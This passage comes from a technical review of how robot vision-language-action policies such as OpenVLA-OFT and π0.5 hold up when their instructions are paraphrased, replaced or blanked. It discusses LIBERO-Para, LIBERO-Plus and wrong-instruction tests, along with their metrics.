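Freezing the encoder might matter. When fine-tuning changes the language model along with the rest of the policy, f in the formula above is no longer fixed. Training then constrains the policy only on the training sentences, so "cushion" can drift away from "pillow" without increasing the training loss. Hill and colleagues froze BERT for roughly this reason, expecting that fine-tuning it over the many updates of reinforcement learning would cause substantial overfitting to the templates. Neither they nor Nair and colleagues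 tested this by reporting a comparison between a frozen pretrained encoder and the same encoder fine-tuned. Mees and colleagues instead recommend training the whole language model, which they suggest might help a policy tell red from blue. Both could be right, because fine-tuning can sharpen contrasts between words even if it also lets synonyms drift apart.

Another possible explanation, more varied training language, fits the older results poorly. Stepputtis and colleagues had by far the most varied wording for each goal, and their arm still lost 20 points. Hill and colleagues used one sentence frame per task. LOReL's training data contained 2,311 different instructions, but a program had built them by joining stock phrases with "and", so they differed mostly in which objects had moved and in what direction. Differences between the studies' tasks and encoders could easily hide a benefit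 from varied language. The only direct test of varied training text in these studies is typo noise, which helped with free-form wording in every agent where Hill and colleagues compared training with and without it. Later researchers tested the idea more directly by relabeling demonstrations with new wordings.

A related possibility is that the older agents had to learn what individual words refer to. In the putting task, "mug" occurs with both "tray" and "bed", and each destination occurs with ten different objects, so learning the words separately is efficient. A policy trained on ten fixed LIBERO sentences would benefit less from this. This explanation is conjecture, because none of these studies varied how often words recur in new combinations.

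The LOReL test has only six tasks, so a vague sense of the sentence may be enough to pick the right one. But the small number of tasks probably doesn't fully explain the result, because VLAs can fail on a LIBERO suite, which has only ten.

LOReL's design may also have made it less sensitive to rewording. Its planner uses language only to rank predicted outcomes, so an unfamiliar sentence can make it choose a bad outcome but cannot disrupt the movements themselves. In many VLAs, by contrast, the network that produces every movement takes the sentence as input. Nair and colleagues also added random noise to the sentence vectors during training, which pushes the classifier to treat sentences with similar vectors alike. Either could explain part of the mild drop, but the comparison of encoders does not separate their effects from that of pretraining.

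Finally, the scores are not comparable. LOReL counts a mug task as a success if the mug moves at least 2 cm in the right direction at any point, and a faucet task if the faucet turns 18 degrees. Random movement sometimes passes such tests. A random policy produced all the training episodes, and objects moved in roughly 80% of them. Successes that don't depend on the instruction still occur when it is reworded, which makes the drop in score look smaller.

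Where the success rate from guessing is known, one can correct for it. If c is that rate, the share of above-chance performance that survives rewording is

(success with new wording − c) / (success with training wording − c)

For the averaging BERT agent in the finding task, c is 50%, so the share is (76 − 50) / (93 − 50) ≈ 60%, rather than the 82% in the table. For the best putting agent, c is 17% and the share is about 65%. After the correction, the finding agent kept slightly less of what it had learned than the putting agent did, even though its drop was smaller (17 points, compared with 28).

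## Controlled sets of paraphrases

When people reword an instruction freely, they often change the verb, the nouns and the grammar together, so researchers can't tell which change caused a failure. In a controlled set of paraphrases, only one part of the instruction changes at a time. *LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides such a set, with 4,092 rewordings of ten instructions.

### The design of LIBERO-Para

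The ten instructions come from LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction identifies the task. Kim and colleagues split each instruction into an action and the objects it involves, then reword the objects in three ways and the action in ten. Using each way alone and pairing every object rewording with every action rewording gives 3 + 10 + 3 × 10 = 43 types of paraphrase, with roughly 100 instructions in each.

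The types come from a linguistic catalogue of 26 kinds of paraphrase and from Susan Ervin-Tripp's 1976 classification of the ways English speakers get others to do things. The researchers left out kinds that rarely suit a command to a robot, such as passives and negation.

| Part reworded | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Added description | "stove" becomes "kitchen stove" |
| Object | Everyday synonym | "turn on the range" |
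| Object | Looser substitute that fits the context | "put the cheese spread in the vessel" |
| Action | Added adverb | "carefully turn on the stove" |
| Action | Everyday or looser synonym for the verb | "grab" or "grasp" for "pick" |
| Action | Split into steps | "Find the cabinet, then proceed to open the middle drawer" |
| Action | Subordinate clause | "After picking the bowl, place it on the stove" |
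| Action | Statement of need | "I need the bowl placed on the stove" |
| Action | Polite request | "Could you pick the bowl and place it on the stove?" |
| Action | Request for permission | "May I have the bowl placed on the stove?" |
| Action | Question | "Is the bowl still sitting on the counter?" |
| Action | Hint | "The stove surface is now clear for the bowl" |

A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the paraphrases. It first reworded the actions and the objects separately, then, given a second prompt, discarded results that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural. It combined the remaining action and object wordings and checked the resulting sentences again. Its instructions ruled out adding a color, size or position, which could have made the target easier to find. They also ruled out names that could fit something else in the scene, such as "dish", which could mean either the plate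 or the bowl.

### What rewording cost

Kim and colleagues tested seven policies, counting different fine-tuned versions of the same model separately. Each policy attempted every paraphrase five times, for about 143,000 attempts in total.

| Policy | Parameters | Training instructions | Paraphrases | Paraphrase cost | Object names kept | Object names reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 4.7 billion | 98.8% | 76.0% | 22.8 points | 89.4% | 63.8% |
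| π0.5 | 3.3 billion | 97.6% | 71.4% | 26.2 points | 88.5% | 56.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, all four suites | 7.5 billion | 96.1% | 63.7% | 32.4 points | 90.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal only | 7.5 billion | 97.9% | 64.7% | 33.2 points | 90.0% | 41.7% |
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | 97.8% | 62.1% | 35.7 points | 80.2% | 46.1% |
| π0.5, action expert only | 3.3 billion | 78.6% | 39.1% | 39.5 points | 50.0% | 30.2% |
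| VLA-Adapter | 0.6 billion | 98.2% | 46.3% | 51.9 points | 66.2% | 29.1% |

Every policy lost at least 22 points. A high score on the training instructions didn't prevent a large drop, since VLA-Adapter had the second-highest score and then lost more than half of its successes. Size doesn't explain much either, since X-VLA came within three points of an OpenVLA-OFT model eight times as large. VLA-Adapter is the smallest of the seven policies and the only one that had no robot data before fine-tuning on LIBERO, so it's unclear which of these, if either, made it so sensitive to rewording.

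*Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* reports a test in which adding eight neutral words to the instructions did not hurt X-VLA's performance. On LIBERO-Para, however, X-VLA lost 35.7 points. A model that handles extra words well can evidently still do worse with different words.

Two comparisons within the same model family are more informative than comparisons between families. One is between two OpenVLA-OFT policies, the first trained on only the ten Goal tasks and the second on all 40 tasks in the four suites. Rewording the instructions lowers their success rates by amounts that differ by less than a point. The extra tasks gave the second policy more instructions to tell apart, but still only one wording per task.

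The other comparison bears on whether freezing the language model protects its knowledge of synonyms. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned only the action expert of π0.5 and kept the vision-language model fixed. This version kept 50% of its successes under paraphrase, compared with 73% for the fully fine-tuned version. When the object names changed, it kept 60%, compared with 63%. So freezing did not help here, although the older agents with frozen encoders gave some reason to hope it would. I would not call the question settled, because the frozen version was much worse even on the training instructions, and its vision-language model had already been through π0.5's robot training before the researchers froze it.

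### Object names matter more than verbs

Most of the loss occurs when paraphrases change the object names, as the last two columns of the table show. OpenVLA-OFT succeeds on about 90% of the paraphrases that keep the names, although these include every kind of reworded action, even questions and hints. When the names change, its success falls to about 40%. The gap between the two columns ranges from 19.8 points for the π0.5 with a frozen vision-language model to 51.0 for the OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites.

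When only the object name in a command was replaced with an everyday synonym, as in "turn on the range", the seven policies' average success fell from 95% on the training instructions to about 72%. Adding a description did little harm to most policies but cut VLA-Adapter's success from 73% to 59%.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between objects and actions to the small number of movements in tabletop tasks. Each object allows only a few of these movements, so a policy that recognizes the object can often choose the right one without the verb. They conclude that the policies match keywords and don't understand what the words mean.

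The ten instructions themselves suggest a simpler reason for the difference. Six of them begin with "put", two with "open", one with "push" and one with "turn on". Knowing the first verb therefore provides

H = 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 0.2 log₂(1/0.2) + 2 × 0.1 log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 1.6 bits

of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the task. The objects provide all 3.3. Only one instruction mentions the wine bottle and the rack, only one mentions the bowl and the plate, and so on for all ten. A policy trained on these sentences could ignore the verbs entirely and lose nothing. The finding that object names matter most may therefore be partly a fact about LIBERO-Goal. In a suite that asked a robot both to open and to close the same drawer, it would have to learn the verbs, and rewording them might do more harm.

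### Indirect requests

Success also declines as requests become less direct. Averaged over the seven policies and all the object wordings, the success rate is 82.7% when the action keeps its original wording. It falls to 65–70% with a new verb or an added adverb, and to 57–63% with a new sentence structure. Rates are similar, at 57–64%, for statements of need, polite requests and requests for permission. They are lowest for questions and hints, at about 48%. The worst combination is a hint with an everyday synonym for the object, at 30.4%.

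Some of these indirect requests would puzzle a person too. The prompt for the generator includes "Is the bowl still sitting on the counter?" as an example of a reworded instruction to put the bowl on the stove. The question doesn't mention the stove, and in the LIBERO-Goal scene the bowl could equally go on the plate, on top of the cabinet or in the top drawer. A robot that does nothing, or answers "yes", has arguably responded correctly.

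Such cases can't account for the main result, though. Questions and hints make up 757 of the 4,092 instructions, and leaving them all out would raise average success only from 60.5% to about 63%.

### Where the arm goes when it fails

A policy that fails on a paraphrase may have reached for the right object and dropped it, or it may have started doing something else. Kim and colleagues tried to separate these cases by comparing, for each policy and task, the path of the robot's hand in failed attempts with its path in successful ones.

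1. They took the successful attempts and recorded the position of the hand over time, ignoring its rotation and the gripper.
2. They reduced each path to 50 points and averaged the paths into one reference path.
3. They measured how far each attempt was from the reference with dynamic time warping. This method first aligns two paths that may run at different speeds, then adds up the distances between the matched points.
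4. They took the largest distance among the successful attempts as the threshold τ.
5. They classed a failure as an execution error if its distance was at most τ, and as a planning error if it was greater.

By this method, the share of failures that were planning errors ranged from 79.5% for the π0.5 with a frozen vision-language model to 95.5% for OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal. The threshold for an execution error is generous, since a failure only has to be as close to the reference as the most unusual success. With stricter thresholds, even more failures counted as planning errors. The method suits LIBERO-Goal because successful attempts at the same task follow nearly the same path.

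These results are good evidence that most failures are not near misses. I am less convinced by Kim and colleagues' interpretation that the policy picked the wrong task from the outset. The distance is a total over the whole path, so it does not show when the hand left the usual route. It could be large because the arm reached for the right bowl, failed to grasp it and then wandered until time ran out, or because the arm barely moved. A policy might also represent the right task internally but fail to turn it into movement. Comparing each failed path with the reference paths for the other nine tasks would at least show how often the robot carried out a different task it had learned.

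Execution errors made up 12.5% of all attempts by the frozen π0.5, more than for any other policy. The researchers suggest that its intact language model often identifies the task, but the action expert then fails to carry it out precisely. However, this policy fails 21.4% of the time even with the training instructions, so many of these errors may have nothing to do with language. The threshold for execution errors also comes from the policy's own successes, so if its successful movements are less precise, the threshold is looser and more failures count as execution errors.

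### Weighting paraphrases by difficulty

An ordinary success rate counts success on "carefully turn on the stove" and "Is the range hot yet?" equally. Kim and colleagues propose a score called PRIDE, which combines two kinds of similarity and gives more credit for success on paraphrases further from the original instruction.

The first is *keyword similarity*. Take the content words of the original, o₁ to oₙ, and of the paraphrase, p₁ to pₘ. A text encoder called Sentence-BERT turns each word into a vector e. Each original word is then compared with the closest word in the paraphrase:

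S_K = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(e(oᵢ), e(pⱼ))

If every content word survives, S_K is 1.

The second is *structural similarity*. A parser turns each sentence into a tree that shows which words depend on which. The tree edit distance, TED, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one tree into the other. The trees contain parts of speech instead of the words themselves, so that replacing one noun with another should cost nothing. Dividing by the combined size of the trees corrects for sentence length:

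S_T = 1 − TED / (|T_O| + |T_P|)

The paraphrase distance is one minus the weighted sum of the two, with equal weights by default (α = 0.5):

PD = 1 − (α S_K + (1 − α) S_T)

For "carefully turn on the stove", all the original content words survive, so S_K = 1. The trees have four and five words and differ by one insertion, so S_T = 1 − 1/9 ≈ 0.89. This gives

PD = 1 − (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.89) ≈ 0.06

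For "turn on the range", the published keyword similarity is 0.66. If the content words are "turn" and "stove", then "turn" has a cosine of 1 with itself and "stove" has a cosine of only about 0.32 with "range", since (1 + 0.32) / 2 = 0.66. The published structural similarity is 0.62, so PD = 1 − (0.33 + 0.31) = 0.36.

That structural similarity looks wrong, because only one noun has changed and the two sentences have the same grammar. A value of 0.62 corresponds to three edits across eight words, so the parser probably gave the sentences different structures, perhaps by reading "on the range" as a location. This example is unusual, since the average structural distance for everyday object synonyms is 0.05. But it means that individual PRIDE distances can reflect parser errors as well as differences in wording.

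The published definition then scores a successful attempt as PD and a failed one as 0. Averaging these values cannot produce the scores that the researchers report. No type of paraphrase has an average distance above 0.42, so even a perfect policy would score less than 42 out of 100, yet Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scores 69.2. The scores must have been rescaled, and the paper gives no formula for that step. On their project page, Kim and colleagues describe PRIDE as weighting success by difficulty, which suggests

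PRIDE = 100 × Σᵢ PDᵢ sᵢ / Σᵢ PDᵢ

where sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A perfect policy then scores 100. Applied to the published averages for each kind of object wording, this formula gives about 60 for the OpenVLA-OFT trained on Goal, close to the reported 58.8.

Every policy's PRIDE score is lower than its success rate. The relative difference ranges from 8.4% for π0.5 to 22.0% for VLA-Adapter, whose successes are more concentrated on easy paraphrases. Kim and colleagues call this difference "overestimation". That seems too strong to me, because nobody knows how often users would say things like "Is the range hot yet?", and neither average is the true one. PRIDE ranks the seven policies in the same order as the plain success rate.

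The easiest paraphrases also count for almost nothing under this weighting, even though failures on them are the hardest to excuse. A policy that failed whenever an instruction included the word "carefully" would lose very few points.

PRIDE is more useful for diagnosis. For all seven policies, success falls as paraphrase distance rises, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.88 across the types of paraphrase. Shifting the weight from structure toward keywords lowers every policy's score, and OpenVLA-OFT's the most, which fits its large losses when object names change.

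### A smaller cost when object names stay

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* reports a much smaller drop in performance for the same OpenVLA-OFT on the same suite, 10.4 points compared with 33.2 on LIBERO-Para. Claude Opus 5 generated the paraphrases for this test, with instructions to preserve every object, color and spatial relation while varying the verbs and syntax. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether each paraphrase was equivalent to the original. The researchers attribute the difference between the two results to object names, which LIBERO-Para often changes.

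The LIBERO-Para scores support this explanation. When the paraphrases kept the object names, OpenVLA-OFT scored 90.0%, 7.9 points below its score on the training instructions. π0.5 lost 9.1 points in the same comparison, and 7.2 in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*. Two research groups using different paraphrase generators thus got similar results for both policies when the object names stayed the same.

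The original OpenVLA is far more sensitive to rewording than OpenVLA-OFT. It lost 36.8 points on Goal with these same gentler paraphrases, even though they kept the object names. The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which differences account for the gap.

The researchers ran each paraphrased attempt from the same starting state as an attempt with the training instruction, which removes some of the noise. For OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, the 95% interval for the drop from paraphrasing is 6.8 to 14.4 points if the ten tasks are treated as fixed. When the researchers also resampled the tasks, because another ten might behave differently, the interval widened to 3.6 to 20.0 points. LIBERO-Para has the same limitation, since its thousands of sentences all describe the same ten tasks in one scene.

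### When sentence structure matters more

For the original OpenVLA, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* also breaks down the drop in success by kind of rewording. This test used LIBERO's Spatial suite, where the instructions are longer because they have to describe which bowl to move. One begins "pick up the black bowl between the plate and the ramekin". OpenVLA made 250 attempts with each kind of rewording.

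| Kind of rewording | Example | Paraphrase cost |
|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "retrieve the black bowl … and settle it onto the plate" | 14.8 points |
| Conversational | "the plate is where i want the black bowl … could you do that" | 28.0 points |
| Typing errors and odd capitals | "the ramekn picked up and put on the plate" | 28.8 points |
| Free mixture of new words and new structure | "the plate is where the black bowl … needs to go" | 38.0 points |
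| New sentence structure | "there is a black bowl, and its new spot is on the plate" | 48.0 points |

Restructuring the instructions hurt performance more than three times as much as substituting words did. In LIBERO-Para, new object names did more damage than new sentence structures, but the two results may not conflict. The word substitutions here were mostly new verbs, because the generator could replace only nouns that didn't identify anything. The original OpenVLA has no score for renamed objects in either test, so it is unknown whether calling the "black bowl" a "dark vessel" would have hurt it more than a new sentence structure did.

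The two suites' instructions also differ. In LIBERO-Goal, a list of the objects in an instruction is enough to identify the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, all ten instructions involve a black bowl and a plate, and the plate can be both a landmark and the destination. I suspect that a policy that relies on word order to tell the Spatial instructions apart is hurt more when the order changes, but the researchers did not repeat the breakdown on Goal, so I can't confirm this. Some sentences in the typing-error category were also reworded, including the one in the table, so that category doesn't test typing errors alone.

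The original OpenVLA succeeds less often as a paraphrase's wording moves further from the training instruction (rank correlation 0.47 between similarity and success relative to the training instruction). The relation is weaker for OpenVLA-OFT, at 0.21, and absent for π0.5. The π0.5 result is harder to reconcile with LIBERO-Para, where the model's success clearly falls with distance. One reason may be noise, since each paraphrase in this analysis had only about eight attempts, whereas LIBERO-Para's correlations use averages over about 500. Another may be that these paraphrases all keep the object names, so they lack the changes that hurt π0.5 most.

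### Do the paraphrases still describe the same task?

A drop in performance on paraphrased instructions means little if the paraphrases change the task. Both research groups used a language model to filter out such paraphrases and then had people check the result, but the checkers reached very different verdicts.

Kim and colleagues randomly selected 5% of their paraphrases, 205 in all, and asked 15 people whether each would lead to the same successful behavior as the original in the scene. A majority said yes for 204 of them. At least 12 of the 15 agreed on 183. The other 22 were mostly suggestions, statements and indirect requests, and people may have disagreed about whether these were commands.

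For *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, one author labeled all 240 paraphrases used in the tests, without seeing their type or suite. The author judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task, although the language model had approved every one.

One check used a majority vote and the other a single person, but this explains only a little of the gap. LIBERO-Para's annotators individually said yes 94% of the time, so a typical one would have rejected about 6%. The stricter question probably matters more, since the author asked whether a robot doing exactly what the training instruction says would also have done exactly what the paraphrase says. The suite also matters. Rejected paraphrases account for 43% of attempts with the free mixture on Spatial, where a small change in phrasing can point to a different bowl or position, but only 21% on Goal.

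The costs barely changed when the researchers left out the rejected paraphrases.

| Policy and suite | Cost, all paraphrases | Cost, only those judged equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 38.0 points | 35.7 points |
| OpenVLA, Spatial, new structure | 48.0 points | 48.8 points |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 36.8 points | 31.8 points |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 10.4 points | 8.6 points |
| π0.5, Goal | 7.2 points | 7.1 points |

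So bad paraphrases do not explain the drops in success, at least by one person's standard. The rejected paraphrases did have some effect on Goal, where they lowered success by 55.8 points for OpenVLA and 17.3 for OpenVLA-OFT. Some of those failures may be correct behavior, because a robot that follows an instruction whose meaning has changed will fail the original success test. The author knew the paper's hypotheses and recorded no reasons for the labels, so a second annotator would be valuable.

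Neither check quite suits indirect requests, because in both, people compared the paraphrase with the original. "Is the spread supposed to go in the container?" is easy to understand next to "Put the cream cheese in the bowl", but the robot receives only the paraphrase. A better test would show people only the scene and the paraphrase and ask what the robot should do, much as Hill and colleagues had people carry out each other's instructions. People's score on that test would be a fairer ceiling for the robot than 100%.

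### Two language tests, two rankings

*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) applies several tests, including LIBERO-Para, to six released systems. Four are VLAs. The other two, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, are *world-action models*, which build on models trained to predict video. Each system attempted the whole set of paraphrases three times.

The two studies' results match closely where they overlap. π0.5 scored 71.3% (71.4% in the original study) and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 scored 75.7% (76.0% in the original). LIBERO-Para therefore gives stable results for a given policy.

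Wang and colleagues also ran the language condition of *LIBERO-Plus*, in which a language model rewrites each task description. The declines in performance reported below use LIBERO-Goal as the baseline because LIBERO-Para's tasks come from it.

| System | LIBERO-Goal | LIBERO-Para | Paraphrase cost | LIBERO-Plus, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.7% | 82.2% | 15.5 points | 91.1% |
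| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 97.9% | 75.7% | 22.2 points | 89.0% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 99.3% | 74.3% | 25.0 points | 83.9% |
| π0.5 | 97.9% | 71.3% | 26.6 points | 86.0% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.9% | 70.5% | 27.4 points | 89.1% |
| FastWAM | 96.5% | 51.2% | 45.3 points | 67.0% |

On ordinary LIBERO, the six systems' averages over the four suites lie within 1.6 points of each other, but on LIBERO-Para their scores span 31 points. Wang and colleagues consider only the runs of π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM faithful enough to the official procedure for strict comparison, and those three differ by 23 points on LIBERO-Para. FastWAM's score suggests that learning to predict video does not by itself make a policy robust to rewording, though Cosmos Policy did much better.

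The two language tests agree only moderately about which systems are best. With d as the difference between a system's ranks on the two tests, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 14) / (6 × 35) = 0.60

where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Six systems are too few to pin this number down. Without Cosmos Policy, which ranks second on LIBERO-Plus's language condition and fifth on LIBERO-Para, the correlation is 0.90. Without FastWAM, which is last on both, it is 0.30.

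Scores are also 13.5 points higher on average with LIBERO-Plus than with LIBERO-Para. This is probably because LIBERO-Plus rewords tasks from all of LIBERO, including many scenes where a policy doesn't need the instruction, whereas LIBERO-Para uses only Goal tasks. If Cosmos Policy relies heavily on the scene where it can, that would explain why it does so well on LIBERO-Plus and poorly on LIBERO-Para. Its LIBERO-Plus losses should then be concentrated in the Goal tasks.

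## Wrong, empty and nonsense instructions

A policy that ignores its instructions passes every paraphrase test, because rewording cannot change what it does. LIBERO-Para avoids this problem because its tasks all share one scene, where such a policy would already fail with most of the training instructions. On the other LIBERO suites, a policy's success rate could drop little under rewording either because it handles new wordings well or because it can do the tasks without the instructions. Researchers distinguish these cases by giving the policy an instruction that should make it fail.

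| Instruction given | Task scored | What success shows | Other possible causes of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | The original task | The policy can work out the task from the scene | The policy has never met empty text and may behave oddly |
| Gibberish | The original task | The same | The same, with unfamiliar words |
| Another task's instruction | The original task | The policy did not need the right words | The wrong words draw the policy away from a task it could have worked out |
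| Another task's instruction | The newly named task | The policy follows the instruction | The policy lacks the movements for the new task |

Replacing an instruction with empty text or gibberish removes its information, but also gives the policy an input unlike anything in training. Using another task's instruction avoids that problem, since the policy was usually trained on that exact sentence. Scoring both the original task and the one the new instruction names is more informative than scoring either alone, because a policy can fail at both.

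### Gibberish and blank instructions

Later papers often cite two benchmarks from October 2025 for the claim that VLAs ignore language. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with strings such as "fdsgfdsgsd" and "xxx". The arm still went for the salad dressing, with nearly the same movements. When they put alphabet soup where the dressing had been and restored the instruction, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing altogether, it reached for the empty spot.

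These are qualitative examples from one task in the Object suite, where each training scene had a single task. They show that a policy can act on a memorized scene, but not how common this is.

LIBERO-PRO also includes paraphrased instructions, but it describes the outcome in two incompatible ways. Its introduction reports "severe sensitivity to even minimal instruction paraphrasing", while its results section refers to "apparent stability" under changed instructions and attributes it to overfitting. The benchmark's headline result, a collapse from over 90% to 0.0%, doesn't resolve the contradiction, because it comes from moving the objects or changing the task. The summary of the main results also attributes the sharp failures to those changes, and describes robustness to rewording as limited and variable across models and suites.

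Both descriptions could be true, but of different policies. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. In a later test on the Spatial suite, rewording lowered OpenVLA's score by 38.0 points and π0.5's by 1.2. LIBERO-PRO is therefore weak evidence for any general claim about paraphrases.

*LIBERO-Plus* reports results for ten policies under seven kinds of change, including new camera angles, lighting and instructions. A language model rewrote the instructions by adding irrelevant conversation, replacing object names with common-sense descriptions, or making the request require more reasoning. "Push the plate to the front of the stove" could become "make sure the plate ends up at the front of the stove". A much stranger version called the plate a "flat surface used for holding food" and the stove an area for adjusting the heat.

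Rewriting the instruction lowered success by 25.3 points on average. Only new background textures lowered it less, while moving the camera lowered it by about 62 points. The researchers describe the policies as largely insensitive to language, but a loss of 25 points is small only when compared with the losses from changes such as moving the camera. The loss from rewriting also varied widely between models, from 14.0 points for an OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites to 49.7 for the original OpenVLA.

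To find out why the losses were not larger, the researchers gave the policies no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT's success on the Object suite hardly changed. They then named a different item in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, and changed the success test to match. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original item. They concluded that the policy behaves like a vision-action model that ignores language.

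That conclusion fits Object, but Object is the suite where training gave the policy no reason to use the words. The results for the other suites are less clear. The text of *LIBERO-Plus* says that OpenVLA-OFT's performance without an instruction dropped significantly only on Long, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* reports a large loss on Goal in the same experiment. One would expect a loss on Goal, since its ten tasks share one scene.

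The scores in *LIBERO-Plus* also rule out the strongest version of its claim. The final benchmark has 1,537 tasks with rewritten instructions, 410 of them from Goal. A policy that ignored the words could do about one in ten of the Goal tasks, assuming that they are spread evenly over the ten originals. Even if it did everything else perfectly, its score would be at most

(1,127 + 41) / 1,537 ≈ 76%

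OpenVLA-OFT scored 79.5%, and the version trained on all four suites scored 81.0%. Both must have used some of the words.

### The wrong-instruction test

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* describes a more systematic test. In each LIBERO suite, the researchers replaced task i's instruction with the training instruction for task i + 5, wrapping around at the end of the list. They kept task i's scene, starting positions and success test. For comparison, they ran attempts with the correct instruction from the same starting positions. Each condition usually had 250 attempts, or 100 on Long.

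The result is a *language share*, the fraction of the policy's success that disappears with the wrong words:

language share = (correct − wrong) / correct

Base OpenVLA, without the OFT changes, succeeded in 85.6% of attempts on Spatial with the correct instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one. Its language share is (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6 ≈ 97%.

OpenVLA-OFT's results depended heavily on the suite. On Object, its success was 98.0% with the correct instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, a relative drop of only 2%, which on its own would suggest that the model ignores language. On Goal, its success fell from 100% to 0%, which on its own would suggest that it depends on language completely.

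The share is an upper bound on how much the policy depends on the instruction. If a wrong instruction makes the arm go to another object, the original task fails even if the policy could have completed it without an instruction. This matters most for base OpenVLA, whose share is at least 97% on every suite, including those where the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

All the wrong instructions on Spatial and Goal could be carried out, but four of the ten on Object named an item that was not in the scene. Leaving out those four barely changed the Object results, with OpenVLA-OFT's share at 1% and base OpenVLA's at 98%. On Long, none of the ten could be carried out, so the Long shares describe what a policy does when it cannot follow its instruction, which is a somewhat different question.

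### How the share limits the paraphrase cost

Rewording can only take away success that depends on the instruction. Let c be the success rate with the correct instruction, w with a wrong one and p with a paraphrase. If a paraphrase does no more harm than a wrong instruction, then p ≥ w, and

paraphrase cost = c − p ≤ c − w = language share × c

This means that rewording can lower OpenVLA-OFT's success rate by at most 1.6 points on Object and 22.4 on Spatial, but by up to 100 on Goal. The design of the suite therefore almost guarantees the small drops that many policies show on Object when instructions are paraphrased.

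The condition p ≥ w is reasonable but not guaranteed, because a very unusual paraphrase could disrupt the robot's movements themselves, whereas a wrong instruction is at least a sentence from training.

The same researchers measured both quantities for three policies on all four suites. The last column below divides the drop in success under paraphrasing by c − w, which gives the share of instruction-dependent success lost to rewording. It is blank where c − w is less than 10 points.

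| Policy | Suite | Correct | Wrong | Language share | Paraphrase cost | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8% | 74.4% | 23% | 1.0 points | 4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0% | 96.4% | 2% | 1.6 points | – |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 10.4 points | 10% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0% | 87.0% | 8% | 3.0 points | – |
| Base OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6% | 2.4% | 97% | 38.0 points | 46% |
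| Base OpenVLA | Object | 87.6% | 1.2% | 99% | 15.6 points | 18% |
| Base OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 36.8 points | 48% |
| Base OpenVLA | Long | 55.0% | 0.0% | 100% | 19.0 points | 35% |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8% | 72.4% | 27% | 1.2 points | 5% |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0% | 32.0% | 67% | −1.0 points | −2% |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2% | 0.0% | 100% | 7.2 points | 7% |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0% | 58.0% | 39% | 4.0 points | 11% |

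OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 have a loss clearly above zero only on Goal, where their share is 100%. Base OpenVLA loses at least 15 points on every suite, but its loss on Long is no longer significant after correcting for twelve comparisons.

Paraphrases can lower a policy's success when much of it depends on the instruction, but they don't always. On Object, 67% of π0.5's success depends on the instruction, yet paraphrases did not make the policy less successful. On Goal, where all three policies depend on the instruction for all of their success, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 keep at least 90% of that success under paraphrase, while base OpenVLA keeps about half. So the two stronger policies follow most of these rewordings when they need the instruction to succeed, at least when the paraphrases keep the object names.

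The pattern is weaker for individual tasks. Across OpenVLA-OFT's 40 tasks, those with a higher share tend to lose more success when their instructions are reworded (rank correlation 0.56). For base OpenVLA and π0.5, the correlations are 0.24 and 0.18, neither distinguishable from zero. Each task had only 10 or 25 attempts, and base OpenVLA's shares vary little because nearly all are close to 100%.

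It is also unclear why OpenVLA-OFT relies on the scene so much more than base OpenVLA does. OpenVLA-OFT's extra inputs or different training objective could have made the task easier to learn from the scene.

### What the robot does instead

The wrong-instruction test scores only the original task, so it cannot distinguish a robot that carries out the new instruction from one that fails at everything. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (September 2026) reports an experiment that can, because it checked the success test of every task, whatever the instruction. The experiment included 21,350 episodes with OpenVLA-OFT and 5,400 with π0.5.

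They call the design a *cue conflict*, a method from the psychology of perception in which two sources of information conflict. Here, the scene suggests one task, but the instruction is for another that is also possible there. The researchers also degraded the instruction in steps: the original sentence, a paraphrase, only the content words, a version with words randomly deleted, gibberish, and an empty string.

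On Goal, both policies did what the instruction named, and did so less often as it became less readable.

| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT does the named task | π0.5 does the named task |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| Some words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or empty | 10–13% | 7–12% |

The successes in the last row came from a default task, not from any understanding of the gibberish. The policies fell back on a task such as turning on the stove, which sometimes happened to be the correct one. A policy can therefore score above zero with blank instructions even on a suite where it depends completely on the words.

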